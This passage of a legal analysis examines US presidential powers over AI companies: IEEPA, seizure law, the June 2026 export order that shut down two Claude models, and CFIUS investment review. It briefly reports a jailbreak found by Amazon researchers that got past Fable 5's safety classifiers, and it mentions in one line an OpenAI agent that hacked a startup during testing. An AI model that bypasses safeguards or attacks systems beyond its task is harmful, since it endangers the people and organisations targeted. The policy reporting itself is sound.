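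Blocking freezes property without changing who owns it. The president can confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who he determines took part in or aided the hostilities or attack. IEEPA therefore does not let him nationalize an American AI company.

Requiring the president to declare an emergency does little to limit these powers. By January 2024, presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and 39 were still in force, according to Casey and colleagues. Congress can end one only with a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and it had never tried before 2023.

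Anyone who willfully violates an IEEPA order faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. Even if the violation isn't willful, the government can impose a civil penalty of $250,000 (before adjustments for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A cloud company that signed a forbidden $50 million contract could therefore owe $100 million, while the maximum fine for defying the reporting mandate was $10,000.

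IEEPA also lets the president demand sworn reports on any transaction it covers, before, during or after the event. He could have used this power to ask AI developers some of the questions that BIS asked under section 705, but only about their dealings with foreigners.

### The exemption for information

IEEPA does not let the president restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The law's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. Another exemption protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value. In 2020, federal judges relied on the exemption for information when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

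Lawyers disagree about how far IEEPA's exemption for informational materials protects an AI model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two Claude models. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that IEEPA would have been an "even shakier" basis for the order, partly because a model and its answers are arguably informational materials. A company challenging the order has already made that argument in court.

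The Harvard Law Review essay describes the exemption in the Treasury Department's sanctions rules as one for preexisting materials. If material must exist beforehand to qualify, published model weights would meet that requirement, but a chatbot's answer would not, because it doesn't exist until a customer asks for it. A company that sells answers over the internet also looks more like a service provider than a publisher, and Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. The exemption might therefore give more protection to a developer that publishes its weights than to one that keeps them secret and sells access, even though published weights are much harder to control.

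The exemption does not cover some items that the government restricts under export control law. If officials could bring model weights within those restrictions, the developer might lose its protection under IEEPA too.

### The 2026 tariff ruling

In February and April 2025, Trump used IEEPA to announce tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on February 20, 2026, that the law did not authorize them. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that 16 other words separate "regulate" from "importation" in the statute and concluded that the two words "cannot bear such weight".

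The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA's clause on regulating imports also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made the clause partly unconstitutional. The government argued that a president who may ban imports must also be able to take a milder step, such as imposing a tariff. Roberts answered that tariffs differ from IEEPA's other powers "in kind, not degree".

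This reasoning would make it hard for a president to use IEEPA to charge AI developers for permission to sell abroad. A complete ban on those sales would be easier to defend legally, because the statute explicitly allows the president to prohibit transactions. The Court described IEEPA's powers as tools for sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", a phrase that fits any American AI company with customers overseas. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

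The ruling is less clear about other new uses of the law. Rozenshtein describes the ruling as an application of the major questions doctrine, but only Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on that doctrine. The other three justices in the majority, in an opinion by Justice Kagan, thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026), the parts of Roberts's opinion about the doctrine are not binding precedent.

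Still, they show how three justices would probably approach an attempt to control AI development through IEEPA. Roberts found it "telling" that no president had used the law for tariffs in half a century, and he refused to make an exception for emergency laws. Justice Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Justices Thomas and Alito, argued that courts should not apply the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. That argument would help a president cut off a model's foreign users much more than it would help a president stop an American company from training the model.

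The case also shows how long a company may have to comply with an unlawful order. The tariffs stayed in effect for most of a year because the lower courts that ruled against them paused their own decisions during the appeals. After losing, Trump announced new tariffs under a different law, which caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, he also kept using IEEPA to suspend the duty-free treatment of small packages. Even an AI developer confident of winning in court could lose a year of foreign sales and then face a similar order under another statute.

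### The cloud customer rules

Biden's use of IEEPA in Executive Order 14110 was much more modest. It built on an emergency that Barack Obama had declared in April 2015 over foreign hacking, and on an order Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. Trump's order required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers for attacks and quickly moving to new ones.

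Under Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order, the Commerce Department had to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own criteria, a model met this description if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster above the order's threshold. Each report had to identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed.

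Foreign resellers of American computing power could have hidden such customers, so the order told the department to require cloud companies to cut off any reseller that did not report these training runs. Section 4.2(d) covered resellers' identity checks, including customers' names, addresses, sources of payment and internet addresses, according to the text the White House sent to Congress.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on January 29, 2024, three days after it sent the DPA survey to American developers. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements in Key Technology Sectors*, the proposal would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to have written programs for identifying foreign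 customers. A company with good security practices could have applied for an exemption.

Unlike the DPA mandate, the proposal also included a power to cut off customers. After an investigation, the Secretary of Commerce could have barred cloud companies from serving a foreign person with a pattern of malicious hacking, or set conditions on that person's account. The secretary could have done the same to customers from a whole country if enough people there were using American cloud services for attacks.

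When the department first asked for comments in 2021, some respondents objected that skilled hackers would get around identity checks. Others thought foreign customers would move to cloud companies outside the United States. Both objections are stronger for ordinary hacking, which may need only a small rented server, than for AI training. Training a model above the threshold required something like 100,000 advanced chips, which few non-U.S. companies could have supplied in 2024.

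Comments on the rule closed on April 29, 2024. It was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to collect reports on AI training. But the emergency behind the rule remains in force. Trump continued it in a notice of March 24, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), and listed his own 2021 order among the steps taken to address it. The department could therefore return to identity checks without a new emergency declaration, and a president could restore the AI reports with another executive order.

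These rules provide little evidence about whether Biden wanted control over American AI developers. He used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to question American companies and IEEPA to ask about foreign customers, which kept each statute close to its normal purpose. Trump had already ordered the identity checks, so two administrations with very different views on AI regulation were willing to impose them.

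### Could IEEPA stop a domestic training run?

Suppose an American company is about to train a model using 10^27 operations in its own data center in Ohio. Its owners, lenders, employees and customers are all American, and it has paid for its chips in full. The president thinks the model could help foreign hackers and wants to stop the training run.

The president could probably declare an emergency, since foreign hackers are a threat from abroad. In the tariff case, the government even argued that courts cannot review such a declaration. But IEEPA would not let him stop the training run, because he would need property in which a foreigner has an interest. The chips, the data and the future weights all belong to Americans, and a threat from foreign hackers does not give a foreigner an interest in them.

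Each foreign connection would give him something to block, though usually not the run itself.

| Foreign connection | What the president could try to block | Likely effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Investor with a small stake | The investor's shares, dividends and new money | None, unless the company needs the money |
| Employee | The employee's pay | Small, unless many key researchers are foreign |
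| Customer for the finished model | The sale | None directly, but the company loses revenue |
| Customer paying for the run | The contract and the work under it | Could stop it |
| Chip supplier | Imports of chips | Could delay an expansion or a later run |

The hardest legal issue concerns foreign investors. Because the statute covers "any interest", the president might argue that a foreign shareholder has an interest in everything the company owns. Courts have sometimes read "interest" broadly. In 2002, a federal appeals court refused to unfreeze the assets of an Illinois charity, reasoning that foreigners could have an interest in property even if an American organization held legal title.

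But a shareholder normally owns part of a company, not part of its computers. If a 2% foreign stake were enough, the president could control the property of nearly every large American corporation by declaring an emergency. Judges who rejected unlimited tariffs would probably distrust that reading too. The argument would be much stronger if a foreign investor controlled the company, although the government also has a separate process for reviewing foreign investments.

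Frontier developers have foreign investors, employees, customers and suppliers, so a purely domestic case is unusual. A president could threaten to block a developer's foreign sales unless it abandoned a training run at home. For a company that earned $4 billion a year abroad, this threat could be more persuasive than any penalty in the DPA. The company could argue in court that the president was using IEEPA powers for a purpose other than dealing with the declared emergency, which the statute forbids. It would have a better chance if officials had put the demand in writing, but it might still lose many of its foreign customers before a judge ruled.

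### Closing networks and seizing companies

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 doesn't require a foreign connection. In a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, it lets the president shut down radio stations and certain electronic devices, or have the government take them over and compensate the owners. Bullock and colleagues write that these devices might include computers and servers, in which case the president could use the section to shut down a data center, but they consider this unlikely.

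The section's wording is a poor fit for AI. It applies to devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, as computers do, but it lets the government close or take over a device only if the device is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress was worried about enemy aircraft following American radio signals. A court would have to ignore that requirement to apply the power to a rack of AI chips.

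A president could also try to seize an AI company without authority from any statute, as Harry Truman did with the steel industry. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. Two laws, including the DPA, allowed some seizures at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It called the DPA's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

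Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result in an opinion that courts still use to judge presidential power. He wrote that the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

A president who seized an AI developer today would have even less support in the DPA, because Congress let the act's requisition power lapse in 1953. The other seizure law, from 1948, covers plants that refuse certain orders for goods Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear program. That description poorly fits a chatbot with millions of civilian users.

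The law is therefore strongly against an outright seizure, but winning in court might not restore an AI company to its earlier position. Although the steel companies got their mills back, officials who controlled an AI developer's computers for even a day could copy its model weights. A judge who later ordered them to delete the copies would have trouble confirming that they had.

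## Export controls, and the 2026 order against two Claude models

Export controls limit what American companies may send or show to foreigners. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used these controls to require a license before any foreign national could use Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so within about five hours it shut both models down for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had decided whether it was legal.

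### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch regulate exports of sensitive items. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes it as the main statute for controlling "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that surveyed AI developers in 2024, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

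Sending an item out of the United States is an export. The regulations also cover reexports, which go from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. An American chip sent to Singapore and then to Malaysia may need a license for each shipment.

The regulations also count it as an export when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and its destination is the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. The reasoning is that a foreign engineer who studies jet engine plans in Ohio can take the knowledge home. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule, but an engineer on a temporary work visa is.

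BIS usually adds an item to its control list by publishing a rule, so any company can check whether its product is listed. But BIS can also privately tell a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. These notices, called "is informed" letters, take effect immediately, without a public comment period. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing broader restrictions.

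### The abandoned rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have added the weights of advanced AI models to the control list and capped chip exports to many countries. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule because it "stifled American innovation". *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the change as a policy of not enforcing the rule, but either way developers no longer had to prepare for it.

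Even this rule would not have stopped ordinary foreign customers from sending questions to a model over the internet. It covered the model's weights, which a company like Anthropic keeps on its own servers or its cloud suppliers'. When Anthropic released its new models in June 2026, no published rule required a license for foreign users.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with more safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers. A source close to Anthropic told the news site Axios that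 the company had informed the government about the release several times without hearing an objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

On Thursday evening, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily, according to Politico reporting that NDTV summarized in *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

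The two sides disagree about what happened in those talks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic says officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to remove both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

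At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night and said the company would have to take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). An order about foreigners was therefore a way to stop Americans from using an American product, which export control law does not allow the department to do directly. The newsletter Transformer had already suspected this in *Washington made a frontier AI model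 disappear*, which argued that officials had in effect set up a licensing system for AI models.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again and allowed access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the restrictions on Fable. The second letter, which Axios describes in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also let him change the list at any time. He withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

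### What the government feared

Sacks claimed that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that the administration had turned to export controls reluctantly. Other officials complained that Anthropic had not taken their warning seriously. Officials also had a reason to treat Fable differently from its competitors, because Fable's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and Mythos's hacking abilities. A gap in them could be dangerous even if the first person to find it did no harm. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not yet good enough at hacking to pose the same threat.

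Anthropic replied on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and several less capable models found the same ones in later tests. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings.

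These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything dangerous, but weaker evidence that nobody could have done so with the same technique. To find out, someone would have to use the technique on a hard target that Mythos can break into and ordinary models cannot. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but did not describe a result like this. Without one, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument.

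Government experts did not fully agree with either side. The same official said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

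It is harder to explain why the order included Mythos, since the jailbreak concerned Fable, and Mythos was available only to approved partners. One possible legal reason is that the two products share a model, so officials who claimed the model itself was too sensitive to export could hardly exempt one of them.

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its fight with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. A White House official denied any connection in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying "our hands were tied". But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he was right to exclude the company, which made the denial less convincing.

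### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

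The regulation applies to a set of named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter applied to every foreign national. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities lend some factual support to concerns about foreign military intelligence, but they call a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government could answer that Anthropic's existing blocks on users in hostile countries did not remove the risk, because a Russian officer can easily open an account from Canada. That would justify checking foreign customers more carefully, but it is a poor reason to cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when it lost access.

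The interim controls under section 4817 raise a procedural question. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the statute's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that "is informed" letters do not require this (S&P Global, 2026). His answer is consistent with the regulation on military intelligence, but the department may still have had to follow the separate procedure in section 4817.

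### Whether answering a prompt exports a model

Both provisions allow controls only on exports, reexports and transfers, so the government had to treat a customer's use of Claude as one of these. When a customer types a prompt, Anthropic's servers run the model and send back an answer. The customer never receives the weights or the source code.

BIS had long treated such services as outside its control. It said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The table compares these positions with the June 12 letter.

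| Action | BIS's earlier position | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sends the weights to a data center in Britain | An export, but a license is necessary only if BIS controls the weights | License required |
| A Canadian employee on a work visa in San Francisco opens the weights | Probably a deemed export, with the same condition | License required |
| A customer in Toronto sends a prompt | A cloud service, not an export | License required |
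| An American customer in Ohio sends a prompt | Not an export | No license required, but the customer lost access anyway |

Congress had also acted as if BIS lacked this power. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate the use of controlled items over the internet, according to CM Trade Law (2026). Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips that they cannot buy. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), from the law firm Freshfields, notes that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July. A court would not treat an unfinished bill as proof of what the 2018 law means, since members may vote for a bill just to remove doubt. Still, the government would have to explain why the House voted to give BIS this power if BIS already had it.

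The Harvard Law Review essay on the order draws another comparison, with object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can slowly work back from object code to source code. By the same logic, a company that provides a model's answers does not release the model, even if someone might be able to reconstruct part of it from those answers.

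The comparison helps Anthropic most with foreigners inside the United States. A company that sends object code to another country is still exporting software, so for customers abroad Anthropic would have to rely on the cloud opinions and on the fact that the model does not move.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this to Claude, and government lawyers could cite those warnings against the company. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, it seems artificial to insist that only text has crossed the border.

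Distillation takes many questions, but the order applied even to a person who asked only one. The rival model also has its own weights, so the distiller never obtains the original model. BIS could address the danger by limiting how many questions each foreign customer may ask, or by requiring Anthropic to watch for suspicious patterns. To uphold a ban on every foreign user, a judge would have to accept that the possibility of distillation makes each answer a release of the model. That conflicts with what BIS wrote in 2016 about potential access.

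### Treating the answers as exports

Rozenshtein proposes a different theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He distinguishes three things the government might control: the weights, the model's answers, and any access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but customers never receive them. The answers may fit too, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.

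Suppose a user in Moscow asks Fable to break into a company's network, and the model replies with the design of a tool that BIS already controls. The design is arguably controlled technology, and sending it to Moscow would be the export, so the government would not need to show that Anthropic had released the model.

This theory works for only a small share of answers. Helping a user in Lisbon with a cover letter, for example, has nothing to do with any controlled item. To justify a total ban, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers and that only a shutdown could. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the legality of such a ban depends partly on how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed.

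But Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter. He named the two models as the controlled items and did not say which controlled tools or software their answers might help someone build. The *Harvard Law Review* essay also points out that the answers did not yet exist, so banning them would again be a control on potential access.

Some lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Loveless, an export attorney, sets out the case for it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*: export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for letting BIS control models, but it doesn't settle whether a person who uses a model has received it.

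The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Applying it to them was also most likely to backfire, since Rozenshtein notes that some of them may have been needed to fix the problem. The legal basis was much weaker for ordinary customers, the people Lutnick most wanted to cut off. A court might well have struck down the order as it applied to customers and left the rest in place.

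BIS could have a stronger case next time if it publishes a rule. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to describe the abilities that make a model sensitive. Every developer would then know the limit, but BIS would still need to show that remote use is an export.

### A lawsuit overtaken by events

Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but did not sue. One of its customers, a San Jose company called Legion LegalTech that makes software for lawyers, sued in the federal district court in Washington on June 23, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It told the court that the shutdown was causing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and that the company could not later recover the competitive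 position it was losing.

Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. The Act makes such cases difficult because it exempts most export control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff has to show that officials went beyond what Congress allowed or violated the Constitution, not just that they decided badly. Legion also had to explain why a customer could contest an order addressed to its supplier.

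Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which ended the harm Legion wanted the court to stop. No court appears to have ruled on the order since, so the department's theory of exports, like Biden's reporting mandate, remains untested in court.

The four members of Congress had asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same abilities, what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Kessler gave partial answers at the July hearing. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI does that kind of work. Amazon reported the jailbreak on Thursday evening and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday afternoon, so any evaluation of the jailbreak before the order took less than a day.

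One of the four, the Democrat Ted Lieu, joined the Republican Nathaniel Moran in July to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, after an OpenAI agent hacked a startup during testing. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that the act's supporters want the government to be able to shut down AI systems. Such a law could give the government explicit power to do so, in place of a doubtful reading of export rules. Amodei has also called for the government to be able to block dangerous models, but with outside assessments and protection against political favoritism.

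### The speed of an "is informed" letter

Fable became unavailable less than five hours after Anthropic received the letter, and a court could hardly have acted that quickly. In its case against the Pentagon, Anthropic waited 17 days for a temporary block, which is quick for a case of that size. If it had sued over the export order on Monday, June 15, and waited just as long, the ruling would have come on July 2, the day after Fable returned.

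A weak legal claim is more useful to the government when it can act faster than a court. In an example with invented figures, a shutdown costs a developer $10 million a day, and a judge is certain to lift it after 17 days. The developer still loses $170 million, and more if customers move to a competitor. It would be better off accepting any settlement that costs less than that and restores the model immediately. Its legal rights affect the settlement terms only to the extent that officials fear losing in court.

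In his letter of June 30, quoted in Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future ones. He reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these promises or circumstances changed. The company had been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years, so it may have been willing to do much of this anyway, but it now had to do so under the threat of controls that the department had already imposed once.

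The order affected a developer's vital interests far more than the reporting mandate did, since the mandate could not stop a release. In June 2026, officials took a finished model away from the public because of one report from another company. They needed few staff to enforce the order because Anthropic shut the models down itself.

Other developers had to decide whether the order was about Anthropic or about powerful models in general. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", as Fortune (2026) reported. If the order was about Anthropic, a company on better terms with the White House had little to fear. But an official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, and two weeks later OpenAI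 limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models. His remark is strong evidence that officials intended the threat to reach beyond Anthropic.

A developer could make itself less vulnerable by verifying its users' nationality. It could then obey an order like Lutnick's by cutting off only foreigners, and the government could no longer use such an order to shut down a model for Americans indirectly. But a large service would have to collect identity documents from hundreds of millions of users, and the company would still lose its foreign revenue and the help of its foreign researchers.

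## Foreign investment review and limits on outbound investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, including AI companies. On its advice, the president can block a deal or undo one that closed years ago. Newer "outbound" rules limit what Americans may invest in Chinese AI companies. Congress has written both controls into the Defense Production Act, the statute used for the reporting mandate.

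Frontier developers need outside money because they pay for chips and data centers long before a new model brings in revenue. In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion in a funding round led by the American firm Coatue and by GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves. Few private investors can supply that much, but sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, can. Several of the largest belong to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. If the US government keeps those funds out, a developer has to find other buyers for its shares and may have to accept a lower price.

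### A committee with a permanent statute

CFIUS takes its powers from section 721 of the DPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). Presidents first ran the committee by executive order. Congress wrote the review process into the Act in 1988, when lawmakers were worried about Japanese purchases of American defense firms, and strengthened it in 2007 and 2018. Section 721 is permanent, so a lapse in the Act's temporary provisions would not affect CFIUS.

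CFIUS and the reporting mandate are less closely connected than their shared statute might suggest. The Congressional Research Service notes that CFIUS is generally considered separate from the DPA. The committee had been reviewing technology deals for decades when Biden used section 705 to question AI developers, and the reporting mandate gave it no new powers.

The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee, and its nine members include the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce. Those two departments took the harshest measures against Anthropic in 2026. A developer in a dispute with either department might also need that department to clear a foreign investment.

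### Which investments count

CFIUS can review any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. Its regulations define control as the power to decide important matters, so no fixed ownership percentage is required. But a stake of 10% or less does not count as control if the investor holds it purely as a passive investment.

In the *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018*, Congress extended the committee's reach to some smaller stakes. These are investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. They count only if the investor also gets at least one of the following:

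- technical information that the company has not made public
- a board seat, the right to attend board meetings as an observer, or the right to nominate a director
- a say in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users probably handles sensitive personal data, since people tell chatbots about their health and debts. It is less certain whether the company handles critical technology, because that term mainly covers items under export controls, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that would have controlled advanced model weights.

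An export order can bring an AI developer into CFIUS's critical technology category. The Commerce Department's order against two Claude models relied partly on a provision for emerging technologies. Anything the government controls under that provision is also critical technology for CFIUS, so Anthropic arguably fell into that category for the 18 days the order lasted.

### A 3% stake, with and without a board seat

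Suppose a fund owned by a Gulf state pays $9 billion for 3% of a developer worth $300 billion. The developer handles sensitive personal data but has no export-controlled technology.

| What the fund gets | Can CFIUS review the deal? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of the shares and ordinary financial reports | No | No |
| The same, plus a board seat or observer | Yes | No |
| The same, plus details of how the developer trains an unreleased model | Yes | No |
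| 25% of the voting shares | Yes | Yes |

Filing is compulsory in the last row because a state-owned fund would acquire a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business. If the developer also had technology that needed an export license for the fund's country, the parties would have to file in the second and third rows too. A party that skips a compulsory filing risks a penalty of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom may be exempt from some of these rules, but Gulf funds are not.

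These rules give a developer a strong reason to offer the fund only shares. A board seat would give the fund just one of several votes on the board but would let CFIUS review the whole $9 billion investment.

### From filing to decision

Skipping a voluntary filing is risky because CFIUS can review an unreported deal on its own initiative at any time. A deal that the committee has cleared is largely safe from later action.

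The parties can send a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. A full notice starts a 45-day review, which can lead to a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, a 15-day extension. The president then has 15 days to decide. The process can take 120 days, or longer if the parties withdraw and refile their notice. In 2025, parties withdrew 58 notices during an investigation and refiled most of them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

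CFIUS can also approve a deal with conditions. It might limit who may see certain technology, require a government-approved security officer, or order regular audits. These conditions can bind the American company as well as the investor, and a government agency monitors compliance. CFIUS received 207 full notices in 2025 and adopted conditions for 25 of them. In seven other cases, the parties abandoned the deal because they could not resolve the committee's concerns or refused its terms. At the end of the year, CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of conditions.

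To block a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might take action that threatens national security, and must also find that other laws do not give him adequate authority to deal with the risk. Courts cannot review these findings. After Barack Obama ordered the Chinese-owned company Ralls to give up four wind farms in 2012, a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls should have had a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but it did not question Obama's judgment about the danger. The government's power to block foreign investments is therefore much harder to challenge in court than its power under Title I.

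Presidents have issued 11 such orders, including four about semiconductor companies but none about an AI developer. The closest precedent may be Trump's 2018 order stopping Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm. Officials feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research and let China take the lead in mobile networks. They could make a similar argument about a foreign buyer of a leading AI laboratory.

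The government can order a foreign buyer to sell a company years after the purchase. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video equipment, in 2020 without notifying CFIUS. In July 2025, Trump ordered Suirui to sell it, and the government sued on February 9, 2026, to enforce the order (Johnson, 2026, *Unsheathing its Sword*). According to the National Law Review, the government alleges that Suirui had missed a deadline to explain how it would comply. Foreign investors also can't avoid review by buying through an American subsidiary because, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke points out, CFIUS treats a company incorporated in the United States as foreign if foreign nationals control it.

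### From Rain AI to the Gulf's stakes in frontier developers

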